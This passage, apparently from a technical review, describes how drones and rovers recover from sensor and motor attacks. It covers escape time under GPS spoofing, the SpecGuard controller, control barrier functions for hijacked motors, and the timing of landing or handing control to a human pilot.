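where *P* is the covariance of the estimation error, *A* the matrix from the dynamics model and *Σ* the uncertainty that each new step adds. Yoon and colleagues prove that *P* grows without limit under these conditions. They define the escape time as the time until the error may exceed a tolerable size, at a chosen confidence level. In their simulation, it was 2.9 seconds at 99% confidence. A formula gave a lower limit of 2.57 seconds, which engineers could calculate before the flight.

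Choi and colleagues measured how long a drone could stay within 3 m of its expected state while the model replaced its sensors. It lasted at least ten seconds in simulated light and moderate winds, but much less in winds above 20 mph (32 km/h). When they falsified all three gyroscopes on a 3DR Solo, recovery lasted about three seconds. They could extend recovery by estimating the drone's angles from its accelerometers and magnetometers, which were not under attack. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated cart that balances a pole, where methods that relied on the Kalman filter's predictions became less effective during long attacks and attacks on several sensors.

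A trusted position reference can stop the position error from growing. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), some drones had such a reference and the others measured their distances to neighbouring drones. After recovery, the position error was 0.45 m for the drones with the reference and 0.56 m for the others.

### Keeping the motion within limits

A recovered drone can still hit a building if its recovery controller considers only the planned path. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) tested the recovery technique DeLorean in simulated environments with obstacles and geofences, and required vehicles to finish within 5 m of the goal. DeLorean's success rate was about 46%, and 81% of its failures were collisions. It was not designed to avoid obstacles, which a drone would encounter in a real city.

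SpecGuard adds a neural network that takes control after an alarm. The researchers trained it in simulation under attack, with a reward for staying well inside 12 limits from PX4 and ArduPilot, such as keeping 5 m from obstacles. It succeeded in 92% of missions without a collision, but it still broke a limit in 13.5% of the attacks meant to make it do so. On real vehicles, it succeeded in 90% of 20 drone missions and in all 20 rover missions. It added about 15% to processor time on the drone, roughly twice as much as DeLorean added. SpecGuard assumes that the attacker falsifies only one type of sensor at a time.

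Garg and colleagues use the barrier function *B* from their alarm test for recovery from attacks on motors too. It is a control barrier function, which means that the robot always has some permitted command that stops *B* from rising above zero. After an alarm, their controller chooses the smallest command to the trusted motors that satisfies

d*B*/d*t* ≤ −*ζB*

for every value the attacker could send to the other motors and every disturbance within a known bound. The factor *ζ* sets how fast the robot may approach the limit. At the limit, *B* is zero and may not rise at all.

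For example, suppose a cart must not hit a wall, and its speed is the sum of what two motors contribute. An attacker can make one motor push it towards the wall at 1 m/s, and disturbances can add 0.2 m/s. At the wall, the other, trusted motor must be able to push back at 1.2 m/s. If it can push back at only 1 m/s, no recovery controller can guarantee safety.

The guarantee therefore requires trusted motors strong enough to overcome any attack. It also requires engineers to know which motors are vulnerable, how long an attack can last and how far apart attacks must be. The controller cannot detect when an attack has ended, so it stays in recovery mode for as long as the longest possible attack could last.

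In the simulation, a 4.5 kg quadrotor hovered at 5 m while an attacker repeatedly took over one of its four motors. The recovery controller stopped controlling the drone's heading, so it could spin, but kept it near the right height and its tilt within 17 degrees. Without the defence, the drone crashed. With an earlier controller that always assumed an attack, the drone crashed even when there was none, because the controller was too cautious to fly it properly. Each attack lasted at most 0.93 seconds, with at least 2.2 seconds between attacks, so the result does not show that the drone could survive a permanent takeover of the motor.

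### Landing or handing over control

The escape time is a drone's deadline for reaching safety. Yoon and colleagues propose that it land at a secure site before then or, if there is none, leave the range of the false GPS transmitter. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) describes a controller that replans the route to do this. In a simulated attack that began close to the transmitter, the drone left its range 11 time steps after the deadline.

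A person can take over instead, but Choi and colleagues cite studies in which people took 3–7 seconds to resume control of a highly automated vehicle. Ten seconds of stable flight would be enough time, but three seconds of it after an attack on all the gyroscopes might not be. A remote pilot may also need longer than a driver in the vehicle.

The person taking over also needs accurate information about the robot's position. In one test, Choi and colleagues gradually pushed a real rover off course with small GPS errors, which the monitor detected only when the rover turned. The model's predictions stopped further drift but could not correct the displacement that had already built up. A pilot who relied on the displayed position would be wrong about where the rover was, so the handover should include a camera view or another position source that the attack has not affected.
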